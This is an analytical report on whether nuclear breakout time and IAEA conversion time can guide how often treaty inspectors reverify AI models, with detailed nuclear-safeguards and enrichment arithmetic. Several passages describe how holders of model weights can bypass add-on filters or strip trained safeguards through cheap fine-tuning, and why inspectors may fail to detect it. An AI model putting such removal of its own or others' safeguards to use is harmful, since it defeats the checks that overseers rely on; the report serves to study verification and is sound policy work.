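# Nuclear breakout time and IAEA conversion time as models for reverifying AI models

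## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reverification means checking that an AI model that passed a safety evaluation is unchanged or still passes. It is needed whenever people keep relying on an evaluation after the testing ends. Suppose two states agree that a model must keep certain safety properties, such as refusing to help design a biological weapon. Inspectors test the model and find that it has these properties. Each state then wants to know how long it can rely on that finding before the inspectors have to return.

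Nuclear arms control offers two precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, plans inspections around conversion time, the time a state would need to turn that material into parts for a weapon. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb once it decided to. Both are measured from the point when a state breaks its commitments. The time needed to strip an AI model of its protections seems similar, which raises the question of whether it could determine how often inspectors must return.

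Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that harmful defection becomes much more likely if states can't catch a defector quickly and reliably. States have less reason to comply if they expect to get away with cheating, and they have a reason to cheat first if they expect a rival to get away with it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and model safeguards

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two of the model's simple processing units, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake. The first stage of training, pre-training, is the most expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds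 of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a relatively small dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it starts from a model that has already learned most of what it needs, so it takes a small fraction of the data and computing that pre-training took. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore alter the model without repeating pre-training.

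Model safeguards are protections that make a model refuse to help with harmful tasks or leave it unable to do so. Developers put some of them into the weights, by training the model to decline certain requests or by trying to remove dangerous knowledge from it. They put others around the model, typically as a filter that screens requests and answers. The filter is separate software, which is one reason specialists distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. An inspector who tests only the model leaves out the filters. If the inspector tests the whole system instead, the results may not show whether a refusal came from the weights or from a filter that someone could quickly switch off.

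Anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass add-on filters, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), since a person who runs the model on their own machines doesn't have to run the filter too. Safeguards inside the weights are copied along with the file, but if a developer added them by fine-tuning, anyone else who has the file can use fine-tuning to remove them. This takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models.

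### What a passed evaluation covers

A model with unchanged weights, run with the same settings on the same requests, should behave next year much as it behaves today, and in that narrow sense a finding about it does not go out of date. But as time passes, it becomes less safe to assume that the model in use is still the one the inspectors tested.

A finding about an AI model often weakens for innocent reasons. Developers keep updating their models after release, often through continual fine-tuning, and they also revise the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of independent audits for the leading AI companies and warns that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". It recommends tying each certificate to stated conditions, such as the model version,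 the safety configuration and how users access the model, and downgrading the certificate when one of those changes materially. It also concedes that there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to require a new assessment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) is stricter, saying that a finding should apply only to a defined service under the recorded uses and conditions, and never to a developer or a family of models in general.

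Both proposals deal with companies under ordinary commercial audit. Treaty inspectors would have a further difficulty, because a change to a model is poor evidence of cheating. An operator would have to account for missing plutonium, but when a model differs from the version that passed inspection, the most likely explanation is that its developer improved it.

A model that passed last year's evaluation may fail this year's even though its weights haven't changed, because testers keep finding new ways to word requests that get past its refusals. Reverification therefore involves two separate tasks, checking that the file is the same and checking that the model still behaves acceptably. A schedule based on how long tampering would take helps mainly with the first.

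### Who holds the weights

With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the file of weights on machines it controls, and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and alter it.

Once a model is published, there are altered copies to verify as well as the original. A model that passed its evaluation can have any number of modified descendants that would fail it, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that no mechanism exists to evaluate these descendants before people use them. Public repositories already hold millions of models, a substantial share of which descend from a relatively small number of original releases. An inspector who retested an original, however often, would learn nothing about its descendants. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety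 Research Priorities* (2026) emphasizes worst-case assessment. Evaluators of an open-weight model have to ask what harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, since somebody may well carry out that fine-tuning.

Closed weights look more promising because the file is kept in a limited number of places. If a customer tries to remove the model's safeguards through the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer can notice the attempt and cancel the result. This oversight only covers customers, however. Under an agreement between states, the party under inspection is the developer itself or the government behind it. That party has the weights, can fine-tune a copy whenever it likes, and has no interest in reporting it.

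Copying a model's weights also leaves no shortfall for inspectors to find, because the original stays in place unchanged even if the copy is altered. Diverting nuclear material does leave a shortfall, which inspectors can look for by weighing and counting what remains. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make the related point in *AI and the A-bomb* that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border, while the digital nature of AI models makes comparable restraint difficult. They add that nuclear energy has fairly hard lines between peaceful and military use, and that no such line separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one.

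### Three times and one inequality

Breakout time and conversion time share a structure that is older and more general than either, and a bank safe is the easiest example. In a scenario from Peer to Peer (2025), the magazine of a legal technology association, the alarm takes two minutes to alert the police and the police take five minutes to arrive, so the safe must resist the burglars for more than seven minutes. If it gives way after six, the burglars can empty it before the police arrive, even though the alarm worked and the police were prompt.

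Three quantities are at work. Call B the time from the start of a violation to the outcome that the rules are meant to prevent; in the bank, this is how long the safe holds. Call D the detection delay, the time from the start of the violation to the finding that it has happened. Call R the response time, from the finding to an action that stops or offsets the violation. Inspection helps to prevent the outcome only if

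D + R < B.

Detecting the violation and responding to it must together take less time than the violator needs to finish. Computer-security specialists know this rule from Schwartau, who writes it as P > D + R, where P is the time a protective device delays an attacker, D is the detection time and R is the response time.

Subtracting the response time from both sides gives D < B − R, which is more useful for planning inspections. The right-hand side is the response window, the period within which someone must find a violation for the finding to be of any use. If the safe holds for ten minutes and the police need five to arrive, the window is five minutes, and an alarm that sounds after two leaves three to spare. If the safe holds for only four minutes, there is no window, and no alarm would be fast enough.

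The same arithmetic applies to guarding nuclear sites against thieves. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, list an intruder's steps backwards from the escape. The intruder needs ten seconds to get out over the fence, thirty seconds before that to cross the open ground, and so on through the earlier steps. If guards need 100 seconds to respond, the alarm must come while the intruder still has at least 100 seconds of work left. Any delay before the first alarm, even from thick walls, does not help the defenders.

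When the violator is a state, the response is much slower and far less certain. According to the Wisconsin Project, a research group that follows the spread of nuclear weapons, negotiators assumed that a year would leave time to detect a violation by Iran, impose new sanctions and, if the sanctions failed, take military action before Iran had enough material for a bomb. R takes up most of that year. Analysts at CNAS, a research organisation in Washington, had the same inequality in mind when they defined "breakout capability" as the point at which Iran could make fissile material so quickly or so secretly that other countries could not detect it and respond in time. Speed shortens B and secrecy lengthens D, and either can be enough to break the inequality.

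The condition is about prevention, but inspection can also deter. The IAEA (2022) glossary lists deterrence among the objectives of nuclear safeguards (the agency's inspections, accounting and monitoring of nuclear material). A state that risks early detection may decide not to try, though the agency calls this effect essentially impossible to quantify. A finding that arrives too late to stop a violation can still bring penalties, and the prospect of penalties may be enough to deter some governments. But a state that expects to gain more from the finished weapon or AI model than it would lose through penalties can be stopped only if it is caught in time.

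### Fitting inspections to the clock, or changing the clock

Suppose now that the bank has no alarm, only a guard who looks in once an hour. A burglar who starts just after the guard has left may have nearly an hour undisturbed, and a safe that holds for ten minutes is no obstacle. The bank can keep its safe and send the guard round at intervals of less than five minutes, so that any break-in comes to light within the response window. Or it can keep its guard and buy a safe that holds for well over an hour. (It could also persuade the police to move next door, which shortens R.)

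The IAEA's practice resembles the more frequent patrol. It relies on conversion time, an estimate of how long it takes to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon, which ranges from about a week to about a year depending on the material. The agency does nothing to lengthen that time. It assumes that the state already has the necessary plants and has tested its processes, treats the estimate as a property of the material, and uses it to decide how soon it needs to detect a diversion. In IAEA documents, "detection time" means the time *available* for detection, which the agency uses to plan how often to inspect. This differs from the detection delay D, which is the time that detection actually takes.

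The Iran deal was designed largely to lengthen breakout time. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, issued in April 2015, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and described limits meant to extend it to at least a year for at least ten years. Iran would remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and give up most of its enriched uranium. With fewer machines and less material, it would need longer to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. The deal also gave inspectors wider access and placed equipment under continuous monitoring, so it affected D as well as B, but its distinctive feature was that the parties negotiated over the breakout time itself.

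A change of government does not affect an estimate of conversion time, which rests on chemistry and engineering, but a breakout time that rests on agreed limits lasts only as long as the limits do. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran began breaching its terms in 2019, and Al-Monitor (2026) now describes it as effectively dead.

### The question for AI

For an AI model, the nearest counterpart to B is the safeguard-removal time, the shortest time in which a specified actor can make the model's safeguards fail a stated test while the model stays useful. The actor must be specified because a national laboratory with its own chips and specialists may be much faster than an amateur. The test must state which requests the model has to refuse and how often, because "removed" is otherwise undefined. The model must stay useful because an actor who destroys its competence along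 with its refusals gains nothing that an agreement needs to prevent.

D is the time from when the actor begins to alter the weights until inspectors establish that this has happened. R is the time from that finding until somebody offsets the gain, for example by withdrawing the altered model or shutting down the machines that run it. R depends heavily on who has the weights, because a developer can take down a model that it serves from its own computers, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

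The first question is whether anyone can measure safeguard-removal time well enough to base an inspection schedule on it, as the IAEA does with conversion time, and whether any time to respond remains after subtracting R. If too little remains for visiting inspectors, states would have to consider the other approach and try to lengthen the removal time. Researchers are attempting something similar with tamper-resistant training, which aims to embed safeguards so deeply that removing them takes an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that robust results have so far been hard to get.

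Breakout time could also be used in AI to measure how long it takes to build a dangerous system, rather than to strip the protections from an existing one. That estimate would have to include the time to gather chips and train the system, and a frontier training run alone takes weeks or months. An estimate for one of these acts is of little use for the other, and an inspection schedule that suits a slow build-up of computing power could be useless against someone who already has the finished weights.

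## How the IAEA derives inspection intervals from conversion time

The IAEA's standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons dates from the early 1970s and defines the aim of inspection as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means removing material from peaceful use to make weapons, or for unknown purposes. The agreement doesn't specify how much material is significant or how soon is timely, so someone had to set both numbers before inspections could be scheduled.

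That job went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside experts created in 1975. According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group identified four quantities that needed values: the amount of material, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it sent its estimates to the head of the agency's inspection department. The group called them provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms. The agency later added them to its glossary, where the amounts and conversion times are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions.

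The IAEA starts with an amount of nuclear material and estimates how long a state would need to make it into weapon parts. It uses that estimate to set a deadline for detecting that the material is missing.

### Significant quantities

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched if it is at least 20% uranium-235, compared with about 0.7% for natural uranium. Both significant quantities include material that would be lost during manufacturing, so they are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that sustain a chain reaction.

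Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are "direct-use" materials, because a weapon-maker can use them without first enriching them or irradiating them in a reactor. The thresholds for "indirect-use" material, which needs one of those steps, are much higher. The threshold is 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium and ten tonnes of metal for natural uranium.

Cochran thinks the direct-use figures are far too high. In earlier work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, he and his colleagues argued for cutting them by a factor of about eight. By their estimate, a 20-kiloton bomb takes about 6 kg of plutonium with little technical skill or about 3 kg with a lot, and a smaller explosion takes less. He also considers the indirect-use threshold loose, because 375 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment counts as one significant quantity, but further enrichment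 would turn it into roughly three significant quantities of weapon-usable uranium.

The dispute also matters for timing. The agency estimates conversion times for a state that has just removed one significant quantity. If a bomb needs much less, the state can start work sooner and has a smaller theft to hide. Cochran thinks the conversion times might also change significantly.

### What conversion time assumes

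Conversion time depends on the material's starting form. The IAEA estimates 7–10 days for material that is already metal, and one to three weeks for plutonium oxide and other unirradiated compounds, with pure compounds nearer one week and scrap or mixtures nearer three. The estimate is one to three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated reactor fuel, because the state must first separate it from intensely radioactive waste. It is three to twelve months for low-enriched or natural uranium, which must still be enriched or irradiated in a reactor.

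The IAEA bases these figures on a state that has prepared everything it can in advance. It assumes that all the conversion and manufacturing plants exist, that the state has tested its processes, for instance by making dummy components from substitute materials, and that it has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The figures cover the time needed for chemical processing and metalwork, but not the time needed to transport the diverted material to the plant, assemble the weapon or do anything further with it.

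Cochran tests the shortest estimate against the first uranium bomb, which the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Its non-nuclear parts were ready before the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge had finished producing the uranium, which is the situation the IAEA assumes. He works out from production records and shipping dates that the Los Alamos laboratory must have made the last uranium components in nine days or less. He concludes that 7–10 days is reasonable for a state today.

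Cochran is less satisfied with the longer estimates. He considers three weeks for oxides unnecessarily generous, because turning a compound into metal adds only a few days. The range for irradiated fuel depends on whether the state already has a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. If it does, it could take plutonium that has already been separated, and the estimate for compounds would apply. If it doesn't, it would have to build one. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study which estimated that a small, crude plant would take four to six months to build and would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after starting up. The estimate for irradiated fuel assumes that such plants already exist, so it leaves out a construction period longer than the estimate itself.

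The IAEA nevertheless assumes, whatever it knows about a state, that it cannot rule out the state's ability to convert diverted material. The agency based the inspection frequencies in its Safeguards Criteria on this assumption. It wrote this rulebook between 1988 and 1995 to set out what inspectors should do at each type of facility and how often.

The premise makes sense given the kind of cheating the agency has in mind. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) treats diversion as one step in a sequence planned to finish at least one weapon with the least risk of discovery. A government with such a plan would do all the other preparation before diverting material, because diversion leaves a gap in the accounts. Testing explosives or casting dummy parts uses no nuclear material, so inspectors who count material may see nothing wrong until the state has only the conversion left to do. Applying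 the same premise to every state also means the agency doesn't have to announce which governments it considers capable of building a bomb.

An operator could likewise prepare to remove an AI model's safeguards by collecting the training examples, writing the code and rehearsing on a different model before touching the one under inspection. An estimate of safeguard-removal time based on the IAEA's principles would count only the final run.

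### From conversion time to a deadline

The 2001 glossary defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its detection. Under the assumptions above, this period should roughly equal conversion time. The agency then rounds the result into three timeliness goals, which are its targets for how soon it should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity. The table lists the goals next to the estimates they are based on.

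| Form of the material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium oxide and other unirradiated compounds, mixtures and scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
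| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal equals the upper end of the conversion range, so a state working at the faster end would finish its components well before the deadline. For unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the goal exceeds even the upper end of the range.

The rule also doesn't account for R, the time governments need to respond. Prevention requires a detection delay D shorter than the response window, B − R, but the IAEA's rule sets D roughly equal to B. An agency that detected a diversion exactly at its deadline would learn of it at about the time the state finished the last component. Other governments would then have only a little longer to respond, while the state assembled the weapon.

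### A store of plutonium oxide

Suppose a state keeps 40 kg of plutonium, or five significant quantities, in a sealed store as oxide powder in numbered cans. The state has a comprehensive agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, but the agency has not concluded that the state is free of undeclared material. Plutonium oxide is a pure unirradiated compound, so its conversion time is one to three weeks, probably nearer one. It belongs to the unirradiated direct-use category, so the timeliness goal is one month.

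Once a year the operator takes a full inventory of the store, and inspectors verify it at the same time or soon afterwards, which closes the accounts for the year. To meet the one-month goal, the agency adds interim inspections between the annual ones. If it applies the goal literally, it makes eleven interim visits a year, about a month apart. At each one, the inspectors update the book inventory from the facility's records to work out how much plutonium should be there. They then check this figure by counting the cans and weighing or measuring some of them.

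The agreement limits how much inspection the agency may do. For a sealed store, the limit is 50 person-days a year, which allows about four person-days for each of twelve visits. For other facilities that hold plutonium, the limit is at least 450 person-days a year.

Suppose the operator removes 8 kg of plutonium the day after an inspection. If the state converts it in a week, it has finished metal components about three weeks before the inspectors return, and even if conversion takes the full three weeks, it finishes before they do. The agency would find the loss within its own deadline but too late to stop the conversion. Reporting adds to the delay, because in routine cases the agency sends the state a formal statement of results within about 60 days of an inspection, though it would presumably not wait that long if this much plutonium were missing.

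### Slow diversion

The monthly visits guard against abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity in a single action. Removing a smaller amount can also count if it is a large part of the declared stock. In a protracted diversion, the state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period, usually a year. A state that took 700 g of plutonium a month would have 8.4 kg by the end of the year, although no single removal would come near the 8 kg threshold.

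Inspectors look for this kind of theft with a material balance. They take the stock at the start of the period, add everything that came in, subtract everything that went out, and compare the result with the stock at the end. The difference is the "material unaccounted for". It should be zero in a store of sealed cans, but it almost never is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has some error. The IAEA's inspection goal therefore has a timeliness component for abrupt diversion and a quantity component for losses over the whole accounting period. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives the deadlines for detecting a diversion of unirradiated direct-use material as one month after an abrupt diversion and one year after the start of a gradual one.

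Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and his co-authors mainly criticize the quality of measurement. They consider a reprocessing plant that takes in 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, with a measurement uncertainty of 1%. The smallest loss detectable from its accounts with 95% confidence is 246 kg of plutonium, more than thirty significant quantities. Measurement error would almost certainly hide a diversion of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

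More frequent checking would help, because less material would pass through the plant between balances and errors would have less time to build up. Kuperman and colleagues cite work by Marvin Miller of MIT, who showed that weekly inventories could reveal the abrupt loss of one significant quantity at such a plant. But an inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, measuring everything and resolving discrepancies, so a plant that took one every week would have no time to operate. The practical alternative is to use instruments that measure material without stopping the process, but Kuperman and colleagues doubt that these are accurate enough.

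The monthly goal is therefore much more meaningful for a store of numbered cans than for a plant full of pipes. An inspector can establish in a day or two whether anything is missing from the store, but may not be able to tell after an on-time visit to the plant.

### Why a month, when metal takes ten days

Cochran defends the conversion time estimate of 7–10 days but calls it puzzling that the corresponding goal is a month. The 2001 glossary gives both figures without reconciling them. The agency's general principles and the terms of its agreements suggest several reasons why it might have set a goal longer than its own estimate of conversion time.

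Cost is the most obvious reason not to inspect on a strict schedule. The agreements oblige the agency to keep the number and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effectiveness, and to seek the best value for the effort. Weekly inspections of the sealed store above would also break the ceiling of 50 person-days, because even the briefest visit counts as a full person-day and one inspector visiting every week would use 52.

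The choice of categories may also be part of the reason. The one-month goal applies to all unirradiated direct-use material, whether metal or compound, and plutonium in civil reprocessing and fuel plants is typically in oxides and other compounds. A month is only moderately longer than the three weeks that the IAEA allows for converting the slowest of these. For metal, a month is about three times too long, but a single goal for the whole category is simpler to administer.

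The agency also relies on deterrence, which doesn't require every inspection to come in time. Besides routine visits, it uses seals, cameras and unannounced inspections to detect diversion.

These considerations explain why the agency might not want to inspect more often, but they do not make a month timely by its own definition. Cochran estimates that Oak Ridge had probably not produced enough uranium for the Hiroshima bomb before 14 July 1945. The bomb exploded 23 days later, after two days of shipping to Los Alamos, the manufacture of the last components and a flight across the Pacific. Monthly inspections could have missed the whole sequence, including the transport and assembly that conversion time excludes.

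Cochran also argues that both the conversion time and the one-month goal are far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing a weapon, a problem that would remain even if the agency inspected metal every week. There would not be time for the agency's staff to write their report to its Board of Governors, let alone for the board to take the matter to the United Nations Security Council. R alone is longer than B, so no inspection interval can leave time to respond. He concludes that the one-month goal is too long to match the conversion time, yet too short for a political response. He adds that in practice the agency inspected less often than its goals required, because it lacked resources and member states resisted.

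On this evidence, the nuclear precedent is weaker than it first appears. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, where conversion takes months, periodic inspection can plausibly give warning in time to act. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's inspection schedule could deter a state or provide evidence against it afterwards, but could not be relied on to stop it. The IAEA inspects these materials more often than others because they are more dangerous, and conversion time justifies that order of priority more convincingly than it justifies the length of the intervals.

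### Letting the interval vary by state

The Safeguards Criteria treated the same material in the same way almost everywhere. A serious weakness in this approach came to light in the early 1990s, when inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The agency had concentrated on declared facilities, and inspectors cannot detect plutonium that a state makes in secret by counting its declared plutonium, even if they count it exactly every month.

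The IAEA responded with reforms that led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. If a state has accepted the protocol and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999, and it reviews each conclusion every year.

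The broader conclusion undermines one of the assumptions behind conversion time, which is that the state has everything else ready to turn diverted material into a weapon. If the agency has good reason to believe that a state has no hidden conversion plant, it can assume that the state would have to build one before using the material. The chemistry would take as long as before, but the total time to a weapon would be longer. The 2001 glossary therefore allows longer timeliness goals in such states.

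From 2004 the agency used the name "state-level concept" for a more general version of this idea, in which it considers a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. Its main analytical tool is acquisition path analysis, which lists the technically plausible sequences of steps by which a state could obtain weapon-usable material. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. One path has four steps:

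1. The state diverts uranium from the declared conversion plant.
2. It makes the uranium into targets at a secret workshop.
3. It irradiates the targets in the declared reactor, which turns part of the uranium into plutonium.
4. It separates the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant.

The agency then sets an objective for each step, such as detecting misuse of the reactor, and chooses measures to meet it. It prioritizes the objectives based on factors that include how capable the state is of following the path, how close the material is to being usable in a weapon, and how many paths pass through the same step. These priorities determine how often inspectors visit each place and how much they do there. In this analysis, the agency does not consider whether the government intends to follow any of the paths.

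The deadline for detection depended on the form of the material under the Safeguards Criteria. The state-level concept instead defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on a path, for example from the diversion to the end of the path. The same oxide can therefore require different inspection intervals in different countries. Inspectors may also detect a later step, so detection no longer depends entirely on the first count.

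Six "state-specific factors" enter the plan as well. They are:

- the type of agreement and the conclusion that the agency has drawn
- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities
- the competence of its national system for accounting for material
- whether the agency can use particular measures there, such as sending data home from its instruments
- the state's cooperation with inspectors
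- the agency's experience of working in the country

The IAEA treats this list as exhaustive and limits it to factual matters, which excludes any general impression that a government is trustworthy.

The agency has limited freedom to vary inspections. In 2014 it planned to develop a tailored approach for every state, but it said that the Safeguards Criteria would remain the primary basis for inspecting declared facilities in states for which it had not drawn the broader conclusion. It reserved substantial reductions for states that had received that conclusion, and 53 states then had tailored approaches on that basis. Tailored approaches gave the agency no new legal rights, and verification would still concentrate on the material closest to weapon use.

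Kuperman and colleagues welcome less predictable inspections and the search for secret facilities, but they object to weakening checks on declared material in exchange. Fewer inspections are safe only if the agency can find every hidden plant in the country and the state cannot send diverted material abroad for processing. They question both assumptions. If either is false, the conversion time returns to days or weeks, but inspectors still visit at the longer interval.

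Varying the intervals between states also causes political problems. At the board's meetings in September 2013, a number of governments questioned the state-level concept, and the agency held six technical meetings with member states the following year. In its 2014 document, the agency repeatedly promises to use uniform procedures and not to discriminate between states with the same type of agreement. A fixed goal of one month is crude, but no government can complain that the agency has singled it out. Any AI agreement that allowed some developers longer intervals than others would face the same complaint.

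### What remains of the goals

The 2001 glossary had an entry listing the three timeliness goals. The 2022 edition no longer lists them in its chapter on concepts, but it still relates the frequency of routine inspection to them, except at places with very small amounts of material, where the agency may inspect no more than once a year. It also keeps the timeliness component of the inspection goal and says that conversion time determines the requirements for timely detection under the Safeguards Criteria.

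The way the agency judges its own performance has changed more. In 2001 it considered a facility's inspection goal fully attained if inspectors had done everything the Safeguards Criteria required there and had resolved in good time any anomaly involving a significant quantity. The 2014 document criticises the habits this encouraged. Because the Criteria listed activities but not their purposes, staff had concentrated on completing the list. For states with a tailored approach, the IAEA now evaluates whether the year's plan was adequate to its objectives, whether inspectors carried it out, and whether they met each objective to the level planned. For other states, it uses the older, quantitative test.

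The agency reports its findings to the board each year in the Safeguards Implementation Report. The 2022 glossary describes the report as containing conclusions about states and detailed information on inspections, but does not mention a count of the facilities that met their timeliness goals. It is therefore unclear whether the agency still compiles that count.

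## How breakout time was calculated in the Iran nuclear deal

The governments negotiating with Iran needed an estimate for only one country, and inspectors had already counted its declared centrifuges and uranium. Unlike the IAEA's conversion times, breakout time depended on quantities that the governments could negotiate over.

### What breakout time measured

The calculations assumed that Iran would use all its known equipment and material to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). That amount was usually the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

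The calculation stops while the uranium is still uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Iran would then have to turn the gas into powder, make the metal core, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile. *Appendix D*, a guide to the calculations by the Arms Control Association, an American group, estimates that these steps would take several months or longer. That is longer than the IAEA's conversion time, which leaves out assembly and assumes advance preparation.

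The calculation stopped at the gas for a practical reason. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard argue that Iran would probably take the later steps toward a weapon at secret sites, and that other governments might learn of them only when Iran tested a device. They say the practical strategy is to stop Iran from accumulating the uranium, which requires knowing how fast it could do so. Both write for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that has published breakout estimates for Iran since before the deal.

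Breakout time also leaves out plutonium. The deal's *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), addressed plutonium separately, partly by requiring Iran to redesign and rebuild its reactor at Arak.

The Arms Control Association also objects to basing breakout time on a single bomb. It thinks Iran is very unlikely to abandon its treaty commitments for one untested weapon, and making several would take longer. But Albright and Burkhard point out that Iran would keep adding centrifuges during a breakout, so it could produce the uranium for a second bomb faster than for the first if it had enough partly enriched uranium. The one-bomb figure is best read as a cautious minimum.

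### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Enrichment removes uranium-238 until the remainder is rich enough in uranium-235 for its purpose. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, but one machine separates them only slightly, so engineers connect many machines into a cascade. Each cascade produces a stream of enriched uranium and a stream of waste, known as tails. The tails typically contain 0.3–0.4% uranium-235, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*.

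Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which take account of both the amount of uranium and how far the plant enriches it. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of tails, with uranium-235 fractions f, p and w. The work is

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x).

The function V is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The formula therefore measures how much more separated the two output streams are than the feed.

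Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapon-grade comes early. At 3.67% enrichment, the level the deal allowed, about 26 atoms of uranium-238 remain for each atom of uranium-235, so the plant has already removed more than 110 of the roughly 140 in natural uranium. At 20%, only four remain. Uranium enriched to well below weapon-grade may therefore need little further work to reach it.

Fuelling a power reactor also takes far more enrichment capacity than making uranium for a bomb. Iran's reactor at Bushehr would need about 100,000 SWU a year, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. The same capacity could produce uranium for about 25 bombs a year. To ensure a long breakout time, the negotiators therefore had to limit Iran to far less capacity than a civil fuel programme would require.

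### How the limits produced about a year

The deal let Iran keep 6,104 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges and use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg of hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67% uranium-235. The following calculation is simple arithmetic, not a published estimate. It assumes an ideal plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails (the depleted uranium left over) and gets 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year from each centrifuge.

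1. Making 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU.
2. The permitted 300 kg of hexafluoride contains 202.8 kg of uranium. Iran would already have spent about 940 SWU on enriching it to 3.67%.
3. That leaves about 4,420 SWU to do.
4. The 5,060 machines supply about 4,550 SWU a year.
5. Dividing 4,420 by 4,550 gives 0.97 of a year, or 11.6 months.

The Wisconsin Project's published breakout times are close to those calculated above, which are shown here in parentheses. It gives one year for 5,060 centrifuges (11.6 months), ten months for 6,104 (9.6 months) and 6.8 months for the 9,000 running in October 2015 (6.5 months).

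The Washington Institute also estimates six to seven months for 9,000 centrifuges, but the match is partly coincidental. Its calculation starts from natural uranium, which lengthens the time, and assumes each centrifuge produces 1 SWU a year, which shortens it. The institute reports that Iran's IR-1s had achieved between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. Under the deal's limits, those rates give a breakout time of 14 months and 10.5 months, respectively.

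### Which limit mattered most

The table varies one limit at a time, and all the results are calculated from the same assumptions as before. IR-2m centrifuges are a more advanced Iranian model, for which Albright and Burkhard use about 3.6 SWU a year.

| Case | Work still needed (SWU) | Capacity (SWU a year) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal's limits | 4,420 | 4,550 | 11.6 months |
| 9,000 IR-1s | 4,420 | 8,100 | 6.5 months |
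| 5,060 IR-2ms in place of the IR-1s | 4,420 | 18,200 | 2.9 months |
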